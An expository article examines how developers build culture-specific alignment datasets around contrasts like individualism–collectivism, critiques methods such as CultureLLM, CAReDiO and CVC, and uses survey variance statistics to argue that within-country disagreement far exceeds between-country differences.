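# Cultural Value Contrasts in AI Alignment Data and the Evidence of Cross-Cultural Psychology

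## What do researchers mean by a culture's values?

Alignment data are examples that developers use to train a language model to behave as they want. An example may pair a request with one good answer, or with a better answer and a worse one. Some developers build datasets to teach a model the values of a particular culture, so that its advice suits a user in Chengdu as well as one in Chicago. Many of them start from a proposed contrast such as individualism–collectivism, between putting personal independence first and putting duties towards one's group first. Psychologists and management scholars have studied such contrasts with questionnaires for more than half a century.

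Suppose a woman writes to a model that her father is ill, that a company in a distant city has offered her a better job, and that she can't decide whether to take it. If she mentions being Chinese, a model trained on the usual contrast may emphasize what she owes her father and suggest that she look for work nearer home. If she mentions being American, the same model may emphasize her career and ways to arrange care from a distance. Either could be good advice, but the only difference between the two requests is her nationality.

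Models already shift their advice with the user's language and stated country. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put ten dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, including one from an eldest child with ageing parents and a job offer abroad. Two other language models graded the advice from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). With no country named, requests in English averaged 4.23 and requests in Chinese averaged 3.95. Adding "I am from China" lowered the average to 3.50 in both languages. Requests in English from users who said they were from Germany averaged 4.40. The graders knew each user's country, which may have influenced their grades, and the two sets of grades correlated at only 0.575, so these differences are rough estimates.

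Whether a model should shift like this depends on whether Chinese and American people differ in their values as much as the training data imply. If they do, it also depends on whether a model can infer anything about the woman who is asking from that difference.

### Culture, value and norm

Geert Hofstede, the Dutch psychologist whose surveys set the pattern for the field, defines culture in BBVA OpenMind's *The concept of culture* as a "collective programming of the mind" that sets one group apart from another. He calls it a construct, meaning that researchers infer it from what people say and do rather than observe it directly. *An overview of the 2004 study*, from GLOBE, a research programme on culture and leadership, defines culture as the shared motives, values, beliefs and identities that grow out of common experience and pass down the generations. Under this definition, a researcher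 who treats a country as a culture assumes some agreement among its people, but how far they agree has to be measured.

In *Basic Human Values*, the Israeli psychologist Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and guide a person's life. Norms and attitudes, by contrast, concern specific actions, objects or situations. The welfare of one's family is a value, while "the eldest child stays near ailing parents" is a norm. People can share the value but differ over the norm. An American son who pays for a nurse and phones every evening may care about his father as much as a Chinese daughter who moves back home cares about hers. A developer who mistakes their different norms for different values would then misdescribe both of them.

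Neither definition of culture requires the group to be a country, and Hofstede himself writes of regional, occupational and gender cultures. He first tried to analyse his questionnaires across individuals, but found that they made much more sense when he compared mean answers across countries. In the online Geert Hofstede exhibition, he recalls that secretaries and engineers answered differently, but countries ranked in the same order for both occupations. He also argues for comparing countries on theoretical grounds, because people usually acquire a nationality at birth and their basic values before the age of ten. Comparing countries is also practical, because survey teams work country by country and researchers can then compare a country's score with its wealth or savings rate.

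GLOBE made a few exceptions, with separate samples for the former East and West Germany and for Black and white South Africans, but most later researchers made none. In *Beyond Hofstede*, Taras and Steel (2009) list ten assumptions that the field took from Hofstede's work, sometimes against his own warnings. One is that cultures follow geographic boundaries. Another is that any difference in values between countries must be cultural, when it may instead come from how people understood a question, how they use a rating scale, or who was in the sample. Taras and Steel also asked 36 leading scholars of cross-cultural management how far culture determines each of 27 commonly measured dimensions. Close to 80 per cent replied, which is fewer than thirty people, but they know the construct well. They rated most facets of individualism–collectivism as affected little or not at all by culture.

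### Who answered the questionnaires

Hofstede's original data came from more than 100,000 questionnaires that IBM subsidiaries in 40 countries collected from their employees between 1967 and 1973. Surveying one company held the employer constant but left out everyone who didn't work there. The current model has six dimensions: power distance (how a society handles inequality), uncertainty avoidance, individualism–collectivism, masculinity–femininity, long-term orientation, and indulgence versus restraint. Each is scored from 0 to 100, with scores for between 76 and 93 countries. Much of the questionnaire is about work. In one item still in use, people rate how important it is to have a boss they can respect. The link between these work questions and family matters, such as a sick father, is a correlation among countries, since Hofstede reports that more individualist countries tend to have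 weaker family ties.

Schwartz started from the individual. His theory arranges ten basic values (self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism) in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. Achievement tends to conflict with benevolence (care for the people one is in frequent contact with), roughly as it does in the woman's request. Samples from 67 nations support the circular structure. *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) reports evidence from 82 countries, suggesting that individuals differ greatly in how they rank the values but that the average ranking is similar in most societies.

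Schwartz built a separate set of seven orientations for comparing whole societies, and calculated country scores from the answers of school teachers and college students. Embeddedness, the orientation closest to collectivism, includes honouring parents and elders, but also being clean, moderate and forgiving, so a high score need not reflect strong feelings about filial duty.

GLOBE asked more than 17,000 middle managers in 62 cultures to rate their societies on nine dimensions. Two of these concern collectivism. Institutional collectivism is the encouragement of collective action and shared resources, while in-group collectivism is pride and loyalty in one's family or organisation. For each dimension, the managers gave one score for their society "as is" and another for how it "should be". An "as is" score therefore describes other people, and Taras and Steel object that many of the items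 meant to measure practices really concern perceived norms.

AI researchers use the World Values Survey most readily because it covers the general public. It began in 1981 and has reached over 120 countries, which together hold almost 90 per cent of the world's population, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey (WVS)*. Its questions cover family, religion, politics, trust and morality. Studies of language models often use the seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022. Fieldwork for an eighth began in January 2024. Researchers who want a longer record merge the survey with its older European counterpart. The merged dataset, the European Values Study's *Integrated Values Surveys (IVS) 1981-2022*, contains answers from 666,907 respondents in 466 surveys across 118 countries and territories. It includes only questions that the two projects have used more than once.

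### From answers to a country mean

A country mean is the average answer of a country's respondents to a question or scale. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four people rate the statement "adult children should live near an ailing parent" from 1 to 5, and answer 5, 4, 4 and 2. The plain average is 3.75. If the person who answered 2 belongs to a group that the interviewers reached only half as often as they should have, that answer gets a weight of 2, and the mean becomes (5 + 4 + 4 + 2 × 2) / 5 = 3.4. In general,

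$$\bar{x} = \frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $x_i$ is a person's answer and $w_i$ that person's weight. The same 3.4 could come from a country where nearly everyone answers 3 or 4, or from one split between 5s and 1s. The mean alone cannot separate them.

To combine questions with different scales, researchers standardise the scores by subtracting the overall average and dividing by the standard deviation. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026), a study of how well models track cultural change, standardises each respondent's answers and then averages them using the survey's weights. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, average first and then standardise the country means. They then apply principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of questions along which countries differ most, and keep two of them. Each country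 becomes a point on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map. One axis runs from survival values (economic and physical security first) to self-expression values, and the other from traditional to secular-rational values.

Ten indicators determine that point: happiness, trust in people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, and two indices, one of post-materialism and one of personal autonomy. None of them covers care for a sick parent, so a developer who uses a country's position on the map as guidance for the woman's dilemma is extrapolating from attitudes to other things.

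### Training a model, or telling it

Developers can put values into a model by changing its parameters. In supervised fine-tuning they supply a request $x$ with a chosen answer $y$, and adjust the parameters so that the model gives that answer a higher probability, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The quantity they minimise is

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

which falls as each token of the chosen answer becomes more probable given the request and the tokens before it. The model learns to imitate, with no example of what to avoid.

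Direct preference optimisation works on pairs. For each request the dataset holds a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, and the developers keep a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference. They minimise

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{p(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to the frozen copy. At the start model and copy are identical, the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. Say that training raises the log-probability of "stay near your father" by 3 and lowers that of "take the job" by 3. The bracket is now 6, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 the loss drops to 0.44.

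A pair of this kind records which answer most raters preferred, but not by how much. The pair is the same whether 55 or 95 per cent of Chinese raters would have told the woman to stay. The model is exposed to the disagreement only if the dataset also keeps the pairs from raters who chose the other answer.

Prompting does not change a model's parameters. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) told models "Your role is an average person from {country}" and then asked them Hofstede's questions. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) uses 101 questions from the World Values Survey to test whether country prompts bring four models' answers closer to the full distribution of a country's answers, a stricter target than the mean.

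In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) turned real survey respondents' answers to the cultural map's questions into short personas describing what each person values, then had models answer other questions as those personas. They tested this on ten countries and territories. For most combinations of model and country, the personas' average answers were closer to the real country means than the answers to prompts that named the country. Adding nationality to the personas improved the predictions only modestly. The researchers tested predictions of national averages, not advice, but the results suggest that a country label largely stands in for information a user could give directly.

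Prompting takes little compute and works on any model. Fine-tuning requires access to the model's parameters, which for some models only the company can change. Abels and colleagues also note from earlier work that models fine-tuned on survey data are worse at predicting answers to questions unlike those in their training.

### The Western default

Developers want cultural data because, when a prompt names no country, models' answers are closer to Western survey answers than to others. Tao and colleagues found this in 2024 for five GPT models, which landed near the English-speaking and Protestant European countries on the cultural map. Nguyen and Ahmad repeated the test in 2026 with twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Ten answered enough questions to be placed on the map, and all ten, including the Chinese models, fell in the self-expression half.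 Their average position was 0.39 map units from the position in the earlier study.

The direction of the lean looks solid, but the exact positions don't, because changing the tone of the prompt was enough to move one model by 2.4 units, about the distance between some countries. Other studies find slightly different leans. Abels and colleagues had a model answer as a "typical human", and its answers placed it among the Catholic European countries. Sukiennik and colleagues gave Hofstede's questionnaire to ten models from 2023 and 2024, five American and five Chinese. The models matched the United States' scores best by a wide margin, and the Chinese models matched American scores better than Chinese ones.

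Researchers disagree about the cause. Jeripity Venkata points to English-language training text and to human raters from individualist societies. Nguyen and Ahmad doubt that training text explains it, because the Chinese models lean the same way and AceGPT, which had extra training on Arabic text, could not be placed after it refused the question on national pride. They suspect the test itself, which consists of ten questions in English, though they did not try other languages. If they are right, part of the default would remain on this test whatever cultural data a developer added.

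*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in the earlier GPT study, naming a country in the prompt brought the later models' answers closer to the survey answers for 71 to 81 per cent of countries, but a Western lean persisted. This remaining lean is the main argument for building a culture's values into the training data.

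## How do cultural contrasts get into alignment data?

To correct the Western lean, a developer needs examples of answers that people outside the West would consider good. Asking those people is expensive, so developers mostly draw on an existing survey or on what a language model already contains about the culture. The work has five steps: naming the culture, finding its values, writing examples, selecting among them and testing the trained model. At each step, it is quicker to assume how much two countries differ than to measure it.

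### Naming the culture

*CultureLLM* (Li, Sitaram and colleagues, 2024) defines cultures by language. Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 into separate models for nine cultures, including Arabic, Chinese, English and Spanish. Where several countries share a language, they chose representative countries and averaged the answers. Jordan and Iraq represent Arabic culture, Mexico and Argentina represent Spanish, and the United States alone represents English. They concede in a footnote that the bounds of a culture are unclear, but a Moroccan who uses the Arabic model still gets the average values of two countries some 4,000 kilometres away.

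*Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Leng and colleagues, 2024) divides the world by country instead, covering 18 countries and using English throughout. *CAReDiO* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2025) also divides it by country and now covers 15. Countries are tidier categories than languages, but choosing them still determines in advance which differences the data can contain. A dataset with one label for Mexico and one for Germany can record that Mexicans and Germans disagree, but not that a farmer in Oaxaca disagrees with a lawyer in Mexico City.

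### Finding its values

Li and colleagues took 50 questions from the World Values Survey, on topics from migration to religion, and gave each culture one answer per question, based on the average. When asked whether men make better political leaders than women, the English model is trained to answer "disagree" and the Arabic model "strongly agree". They present the Arabic answer as something that "Arabic culture believes". The training data no longer represents the views of Iraqis who disagree or Americans who agree, however many there are, and no later step restores them.

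Xu and colleagues reduced each country's responses to the majority answer and used it to score their models. A majority vote can turn a small difference into a contrast. If 52 per cent of people agree with a statement in one country and 48 per cent in another, the majority answers are opposites, although you could pair 96 of every 100 people in one country with someone in the other who gave the same answer.

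For China, researchers can also start from an official list, the twelve "core socialist values" that the state promotes through schools, policy and the media. These include prosperity, democracy, harmony, freedom, equality and the rule of law, as well as personal virtues such as patriotism, integrity and friendship. In *CVC*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025) used this list to build a corpus of Chinese value rules, which they renamed C-VARC in a later version. They drew on a literature review and a panel of experts to divide the twelve values into 50 narrower ones. They then collected short rules of conduct, such as that you should help others, and sorted them under these headings. The corpus contains 257,609 rules.

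Wu and colleagues argue that the official values have become deeply ingrained in how Chinese people think and behave. They may be right, but the list itself only shows what the state wants citizens to value. A developer who trains a model on the list will get one that follows official values, but would have to ask people to learn how many share them.

The rules have mixed origins. Many come from the question-and-answer site Zhihu, the *People's Daily* and similar Chinese sources. But 71,411 of the initial 262,089 rules, or 27 per cent, come from Social Chemistry 101 and the Moral Integrity Corpus, two English-language collections that Wu and colleagues criticise for Western bias. Wu and colleagues removed near-duplicates and used a Chinese language model, Qwen2.5-72B, to filter out rules that were incomplete, off topic or at odds with the Chinese framework. That left 11 per cent of one collection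 and 34 per cent of the other. An unknown share of the removed rules were duplicates or fragments, so these low rates don't measure moral disagreement.

Wu and colleagues describe the surviving rules as basic ones about matters such as friendliness and integrity. Including them makes sense if the aim is to describe what Chinese people value, which presumably includes honesty and friendliness. But it also means that more than a quarter of the initial rules would fit equally well in an American collection.

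### Writing the examples

Fifty questions are not enough text to train on, so Li and colleagues had GPT-4 reword each question and swap in synonyms while they kept the answer fixed. Their settings allow ten variants of each question, or 500 per culture. A filter was supposed to keep only variants with the same meaning, but one that they print as equivalent turns the wish to make one's parents proud into "the goal to bring vanity to my parents". The rewording adds no new opinions, so a model is trained on the same average answer to each question up to eleven times.

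*CulturePark* (2024) used language models to write the opinions as well. Agents played people from different cultures and talked to each other, with "cognitive conflicts" built into the conversations to draw out differences. This produced 41,000 samples on norms, opinions and customs. An agent playing a Korean can draw only on what the model has learned about Koreans. And if the setup encourages two agents to disagree, their disagreement is not evidence of how often Koreans and Americans disagree.

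Yao and colleagues applied the idea of conflict systematically. The first version of their paper covered five cultures and stated, citing Hofstede, that Asian cultures put collectivism first and Western cultures put individualism first. Their list of topics includes Hofstede's six dimensions, Schwartz's ten values and headings such as "Respect Elders" and "Family Obligations". A language model writes questions for each topic and then adapts them to each culture.

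In their example of adapting a question, Yao and colleagues consider "How important is family to you?" weak because people from different cultures all tend to answer that family is important. They propose asking collectivist cultures how elders influence family decisions, and individualist cultures whether family members should be independent of each other. A psychologist would report the similar answers as a result, but Yao and colleagues treat them as a fault in the question. Their rewrite makes it impossible to find that similarity again, because the two groups no longer answer the same question.

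The revised version of March 2026 extends the dataset, CARDSet, to 15 countries and runs the procedure in a loop. A language model answers a question as someone from the target country. Yao and colleagues instruct it to give points that are widely accepted there and to stress those that are "distinctive and unique" to the country. They also give it answers written for other countries and instruct it to consider how people in the target country might approach the matter differently. After scoring the answers, the model rewrites the question to bring out distinctive features "while avoiding points common across cultures".

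The woman whose father is ill might do well to find out how serious the illness is, ask him what he wants, and see whether the company would let her start later. The instructions steer the model away from this advice because people in both Chengdu and Chicago could give it.

### Selecting for difference

Xu and colleagues generated 12,847 new questions from 260 World Values Survey questions. They had Llama 3, a small open model from Meta, answer each new question with no country named and then as a person from each of the 18 countries. They kept the question and the new answer as a training example only if naming the country changed the answer. This gave 62,127 examples out of about 231,000 possible ones. They dropped the rest, nearly three quarters, because the country made no difference to Llama's answer.

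Xu and colleagues assume that the answers that shifted are the most representative of a culture. These answers are the model's guesses about how a Thai or a Kenyan differs from its own Western-leaning default. Some of the guesses are right. The model's average agreement with the real majority answers rose from 66.2 out of 100 with prompting alone to 67.3 after training, though it fell slightly for China and more for Ethiopia.

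In *CAReDiO*, preferring what is different becomes a formula. Yao and colleagues look for questions $x$ and answers $y$ that are common in the target culture $c$ and rare in $K$ other cultures. In its simplest form, they maximise

$$p_c(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{c_k}(x,y)$$

where $p_c$ is the probability of the question and answer in the target culture, $p_{c_k}$ the probability in another culture, and $\lambda$ the weight on being distinctive.

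Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and, to use invented numbers for the woman's dilemma, 60 per cent of people in China and 55 per cent of people elsewhere would advise her to talk it over with her father before she decides. Another 30 per cent in China, but only 2 per cent elsewhere, would tell her that a daughter has to stay. "Talk it over" scores 0.60 − 0.55 = 0.05. "Stay" scores 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28 and goes into the dataset as the Chinese answer, although twice as many people in China hold the other view. The majority view would score higher only if $\lambda$ were below about 0.57.

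Nobody knows the true probabilities, so Yao and colleagues approximate them. For distinctiveness they use a classifier, which compares the text of an answer with answers written for the other cultures. It returns $\phi$, the estimated probability that the answer comes from none of them. The score is

$$\Gamma(y \mid x) = \phi\left[\log\frac{\phi}{1-\phi} + \log\frac{1-\alpha}{2\alpha}\right] + \log(1-\phi)$$

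where $\alpha$ is the weight of the target culture. If all 15 cultures have equal weight, an answer that the classifier can't place ($\phi = 0.5$) scores 0.28, and one that it is 95 per cent sure about scores 1.65.

In a check on the United States, China, Japan and Poland, the classifier distinguished the cultures with 91 to 95 per cent accuracy. Yao and colleagues infer that the differences between cultures are "not small". But they tested the classifier on answers from their own synthetic data, which a model had written under instructions to be distinctive, so the accuracy shows that the instructions worked. Measuring how far Japan and Poland differ, for example, would require answers from real Japanese and Polish people.

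### Does representativeness protect the majority view?

Yao and colleagues optimise representativeness as well as distinctiveness, to keep a striking minority view from winning. They have a language model play a panel of raters: 15 ordinary citizens with demographic profiles from the World Values Survey, a few experts such as sociologists, and three cross-cultural researchers from abroad. The idea comes from cultural consensus theory, which treats agreement among informants who know a culture as evidence of what that culture shares. Pooling the ratings should cancel out individual quirks, and a view held by 60 per cent of the country should outrank minority views.

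Whether it does depends on what "representative" means. Yao and colleagues define the score of an answer as

$$\Delta_c(y \mid x) = \log p(c \mid x,y) - \log p(c \mid x)$$

which is how much more probable the culture becomes once one has seen the answer. In an appendix they show that, by Bayes' theorem, this equals $\log p(y \mid x,c) - \log p(y \mid x)$. The score therefore compares how likely the answer is in that culture with how likely it is when no culture is named. It is another measure of difference.

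The woman's dilemma shows this. If the probability with no country named equals the share elsewhere, "talk it over" scores log(0.60/0.55) = 0.09 and "stay" scores log(0.30/0.02) = 2.71. The minority view again scores higher, by a wider margin than before. The accompanying theorem assumes that all candidate answers are about equally common in the target culture. Under that assumption, answers with higher scores change the model more per training step, which is a sound reason to prefer them. The theorem does not help in choosing between a view held by 60 per cent and one held by 30.

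The procedure is better than the theory here. The simulated raters judge typicality, marking each point in an answer from 1 to 5 for how representative it is of the country, and a competent rater would probably put the 60 per cent view first. This is a real safeguard, but it depends on how good the raters are. Yao and colleagues tested a GPT-5 panel of seven such roles on opinion surveys from seven countries. The panel picked the country's most popular answer 59.9 per cent of the time, compared with 58.6 per cent for single roles. Pooling therefore helped slightly, but the panel still missed the most popular answer about two times in five.

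There is still a good argument for selecting examples this way. Language models already say that family matters, so training them on it again wastes money, and a small dataset should concentrate on what they get wrong. Yao and colleagues report top performance on one test with as few as 100 examples per culture. The argument works if the model keeps giving the shared answers after training on examples chosen to differ. This becomes doubtful with direct preference optimisation, which Yao and colleagues propose as a future step, using answers written for other cultures as the rejected answers. The Chinese model could then be trained to avoid a Korean answer that most Chinese people would also give. In their experiments so far, they used only supervised fine-tuning.

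The resulting values are familiar. Yao and colleagues present filial piety as a defining value that CARDSet captures for China, and "Inclusive & Diverse" as one for the United States. They fault *CulturePark* for covering shared topics such as gender equality. Inclusiveness is an odd choice to represent Americans, who argue about it fiercely. The choice of filial piety affects the advice a model gives. When asked whether it is okay to cut off one's family, the untrained Llama model replies that boundaries may be necessary in cases of abuse or neglect. The version for China replies that harmony and filial piety are foundational. It allows for temporary separation in extreme cases, but adds that families are expected to repair the relationship. Someone with a violent father may need the untrained model's plainer answer, regardless of what most people in their country think of filial piety.

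### Testing the model

A good test would compare the trained model's answers with the views of people in the country. Early tests did this only in part. Li and colleagues tested their models on 59 datasets for tasks such as detecting hate speech and spam, and the models beat GPT-3.5 by 8.1 per cent on average. This shows that the training was useful for moderating content in several languages, but not that Arabs hold the values in the training data. *CulturePark* did test values, using Hofstede's dimensions. Countries are known to differ on those dimensions, so agreement with them can't show whether a model exaggerates differences on other values.

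Yao and colleagues used a wider set of tests, including two based on real survey answers. One measures how often a model picks a country's most popular answer on the Global Attitudes surveys, and the other scores agreement with the World Values Survey out of 100. They also used questions from Prism, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the replies from 1 to 5. Each cell below gives the average with no country named, then with the country named in the prompt, then after training on CARDSet.

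| Model | Global Attitudes (%) | World Values Survey (0–100) | Prism rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.3 / 55.8 / 56.2 | 59.7 / 65.0 / 65.3 | 2.10 / 3.36 / 3.87 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 51.8 / 54.8 / 58.3 | 64.8 / 67.2 / 68.0 | 2.17 / 4.57 / 4.63 |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.7 / 53.8 / 56.6 | 60.9 / 69.9 / 69.7 | 2.13 / 4.27 / 4.34 |

Naming the country in the prompt produces most of the improvement on the World Values Survey and on Prism. Training then adds at most three and a half points on the Global Attitudes surveys and almost nothing on the World Values Survey. It improves on prompting most clearly for the smallest model on Prism. Yao and colleagues also trained that model on examples selected only for representativeness or only for distinctiveness, and in both cases it did slightly worse on Global Attitudes than with prompting alone.

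The Prism ratings are high partly because of how Yao and colleagues set up the test. They kept only questions on which answers from different cultures clearly differed, so the test, like the training data, left out what cultures share. Three native annotators per country also compared replies for the United States, China, Japan and Poland, and they preferred the model trained on CARDSet. But the marking scheme gives 1 out of 5 to a reply that conflicts with the culture and 2 to one that is culturally neutral and usable anywhere. Higher marks require cultural cues, so advice that everyone in both China and Poland endorses can't get more than 2.

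One published example shows what such a scheme rewards. A person writes that they have struggled with honesty since childhood and would like to change. The untrained Llama model's reply is advice to start with small steps and perhaps see a therapist. The reply from the model trained for the United Kingdom is about British culture instead. It describes honesty as a cornerstone of relationships there, British humour as a help with difficult truths, and "keeping it British" as a way to balance honesty with politeness.

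Yao and colleagues also tested whether training could teach models to distinguish neighbouring countries. On the Global Attitudes questions, models trained for China, Japan and South Korea did better on their own country than on the other two by an average of 5.3 points, compared with 2.4 points for models trained on *CulturePark*'s data. Only 1.2 points of the improvement came from a better fit with the model's own country, and the rest came from a worse fit with its neighbours. For example, the South Korean model matched the most popular Japanese answer 45.5 per cent of the time, down from 50.5. Yao and colleagues count this as a success, which it is if the three populations really differ that much.

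### When the "Chinese" answer is also the American one

Wu and colleagues carried out a test that could have gone against them. They picked six themes on which they had found English-language rules that conflict with Chinese values, and had a model write 170 scenarios. Each scenario comes with an option based on a Chinese rule, one based on an English-language rule, and a distractor. Seven language models and five Chinese annotators made their choices. Grouping the models by their developers' country gives these percentages for the Chinese option:

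| Theme | Three Chinese models | Four US models | Chinese annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Suicide | 95 | 95 | 97 |
| Firearms | 91 | 83 | 98 |
| Prejudice | 83 | 79 | 80 |
| Surrogacy | 80 | 59 | 96 |
| Politics | 68 | 37 | 86 |

Politics was the only theme on which the US models chose the Chinese option less than half the time, and even there Qwen, a Chinese model, chose it less often (39 per cent) than GPT-4o or Llama 3 (47 per cent each). The two groups of models were level on suicide. One explanation is that much of what the corpus presents as Chinese is common to both countries. Another is that commercial developers everywhere train their models to discourage drug use and suicide, in which case results on these themes reflect safety training more than culture. The English-language rules may also represent American opinion poorly, since Wu and colleagues hand-picked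 them for clashing with Chinese values. All three explanations weaken the case for a distinct set of Chinese values outside politics and, to a lesser degree, surrogacy.

The first version of the paper claimed more than this. Its abstract presents the results as confirming the corpus's "universality" as well as its cultural relevance and strong alignment with Chinese values. The corpus can have all three qualities, but the more universal it is, the less a model can learn from it about how China differs. The later version narrows the scope and states limitations.

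Wu and colleagues also generated moral dilemmas from pairs of conflicting rules and gave nearly 11,000 of them to 17 models. The Chinese models' choices mostly had a similarity above 0.80 with each other, and between 0.69 and 0.76 with those of models such as Claude 3 Sonnet. This is evidence of a modest difference by origin.

### The contrast as a yardstick

Researchers can also build the contrast into their audits of models. *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (Segerer, 2025) at least states it as a hypothesis that could fail. The paper assumes that Western societies favour autonomy and achievement, while Eastern societies shaped by Confucianism favour harmony and communal responsibility. It predicts that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 will put more weight than ChatGPT and Gemini on self-transcendence (Schwartz's benevolence and universalism) and less on self-enhancement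 (power and achievement). To test this, Segerer gave all three models a 40-item questionnaire in which they rated how much they resembled various people.

The prediction about self-transcendence failed, as all three models rated it highly and DeepSeek showed no special preference for it. The prediction about self-enhancement held, but the estimated effect of −2.08 was imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval from −5.28 to −0.10. DeepSeek's explanations suggest a more mundane reason than Confucian influence. Its stated reason for the low ratings was that, as an AI, it has no personal goals or ambitions, whereas Gemini's explanations counted doing its job well as a kind of success. Segerer acknowledges that the result may reflect how DeepSeek's developers want a chatbot to present itself. The three models gave similar ratings to conformity, tradition and security, which are closer to what most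 people mean by collectivism.

Jeripity Venkata found that models' advice on ten dilemmas shifted with the user's country, then compared that advice with World Values Survey answers. Across ten countries, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers on a scale of 1 to 5, and for Nigeria the gap was 1.85 points. Japan was the exception, with advice 0.43 points more collectivist than its survey score of 4.07, the most individualist of the ten.

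These gaps rest on doubtful survey scores. Jeripity Venkata converted each country's average on a survey question to the 1–5 scale, and some countries ended up at exactly 1.00 or 5.00. A country's average can lie at the very end of the response scale, which is the paper's explanation for these scores, only if every respondent gives the same extreme answer. More likely, the conversion stretched the distances between countries, which would inflate or shrink the gaps by unknown amounts. The overall score also combines questions about different things. China's 2.55, for example, includes a 1.00 on one question and a 4.99 on the importance of religion, where caring little about religion counts as individualist.

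The advice scores don't depend on the conversion. For users who wrote in English and said where they were from, the scores averaged 3.50 for Japan, the same as for China and Mexico, and 3.05 for India. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models apply an outdated stereotype of Japan as group-minded. They may well do so, but showing it requires a sound measure of how individualist Japanese people are and how much they differ from one another.

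## How much do values differ between countries compared with within them?

If you asked every adult in the world whether grown children should live near an ailing parent, the answers would vary both because countries have different averages and because people within each country disagree. The between-country share is the fraction of all the variation that lies between the country averages. Knowing that a woman with an ill father is Chinese would help a model predict her answer a great deal if the share were 80 per cent, but very little if it were 5 per cent. With so low a share, the model would do better to ask her.

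### From a share to an overlap

Statisticians call the share the intraclass correlation and write it as

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_B^2}{\sigma_B^2 + \sigma_W^2}$$

where $\sigma_B^2$ is the variance of the country means (their average squared distance from the world mean) and $\sigma_W^2$ is the variance of people's answers around the mean of their own country.

Suppose two countries have four respondents each. Those in country A answer 5, 4, 4 and 3, with a mean of 4, and those in country B answer 4, 3, 3 and 2, with a mean of 3. The squared distances of all eight answers from the overall mean of 3.5 add up to 6. If everyone had given exactly their country's mean, they would add up to 2. So a third of the variation is between the countries and two thirds is within them. In samples this small, part of the gap between the means is due to chance, and researchers subtract an estimate of it, though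 this correction hardly matters with a thousand respondents per country.

A percentage of variance is hard to picture, so it helps to turn it into an overlap. Imagine one country whose mean lies one between-country standard deviation (the square root of $\sigma_B^2$) above the world mean, and another whose mean lies equally far below. Dividing the gap between them by the standard deviation within countries gives

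$$d = \frac{2\sigma_B}{\sigma_W} = 2\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}}$$

so $d$ measures the gap in units of the ordinary disagreement among compatriots. If the answers in both countries follow bell curves of the same width, the curves have this much of their area in common:

$$\text{overlap} = 2\,\Phi(-d/2)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$.

With a share of 0.20, $d$ is 1.0 and the overlap is 62 per cent. With a share of 0.05, $d$ is 0.46 and the overlap is 82 per cent. If we pick one person at random from each country, the person from the higher-scoring country gives the higher answer 76 times in 100 when the share is 0.20 and 63 times in 100 when it is 0.05, compared with 50 by chance.

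If country means also follow a bell curve, only about one pair of countries in six is further apart than this one. Countries near opposite ends of the ranking overlap less. If one is two standard deviations above the world mean and the other two below, they overlap by 32 per cent when the between-country share of variance is 0.20, and by 65 per cent when it is 0.05.

A small difference between two countries' averages also produces a larger relative difference at the extremes. With a share of 0.05, people whose answers lie more than two within-country standard deviations above the world mean make up 3.8 per cent of the higher-scoring country and 1.3 per cent of the lower-scoring one. A visitor who remembers only the most devoted sons and daughters would see about three times as many of them in one country as in the other, and could easily conclude that the two populations differ much more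 than they do.

### Estimates from individual people

Hofstede drew the best-known contrasts between countries from surveys of IBM employees, but by his own figure nationality accounted for only 4.2 per cent of the variation in the data. The management scholar McSweeney, in *Fashion founded on a flaw*, traces that figure to *Culture's Consequences*, the 1980 book that presented the surveys, and to its second edition of 2001. On that figure, two countries one standard deviation either side of the mean overlap by 83 per cent.

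Gerhart and Fang (2005), in *National culture and human resource management*, reexamined results from Hofstede and other early studies. They looked at how much variance country explains and found only weak support for the assumptions behind the interest in national culture. The original researchers had relied on tests of statistical significance, which are used to judge whether a difference is likely to be more than chance. With more than 100,000 questionnaires, a difference can pass such a test and still be too small to matter.

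Later authors give different numbers for this reanalysis. McSweeney puts the share at about 2 to 4 per cent of the differences in individuals' values. *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) gives 1 to 7 per cent for the survey questions behind the dimensions. Single questions probably vary more than values in general, which may explain the wider range. Hofstede's 4.2 per cent is within the wider range and just above the narrower one. McSweeney also cites 1.2 per cent for individualism, from a meta-analysis by Oyserman and colleagues.

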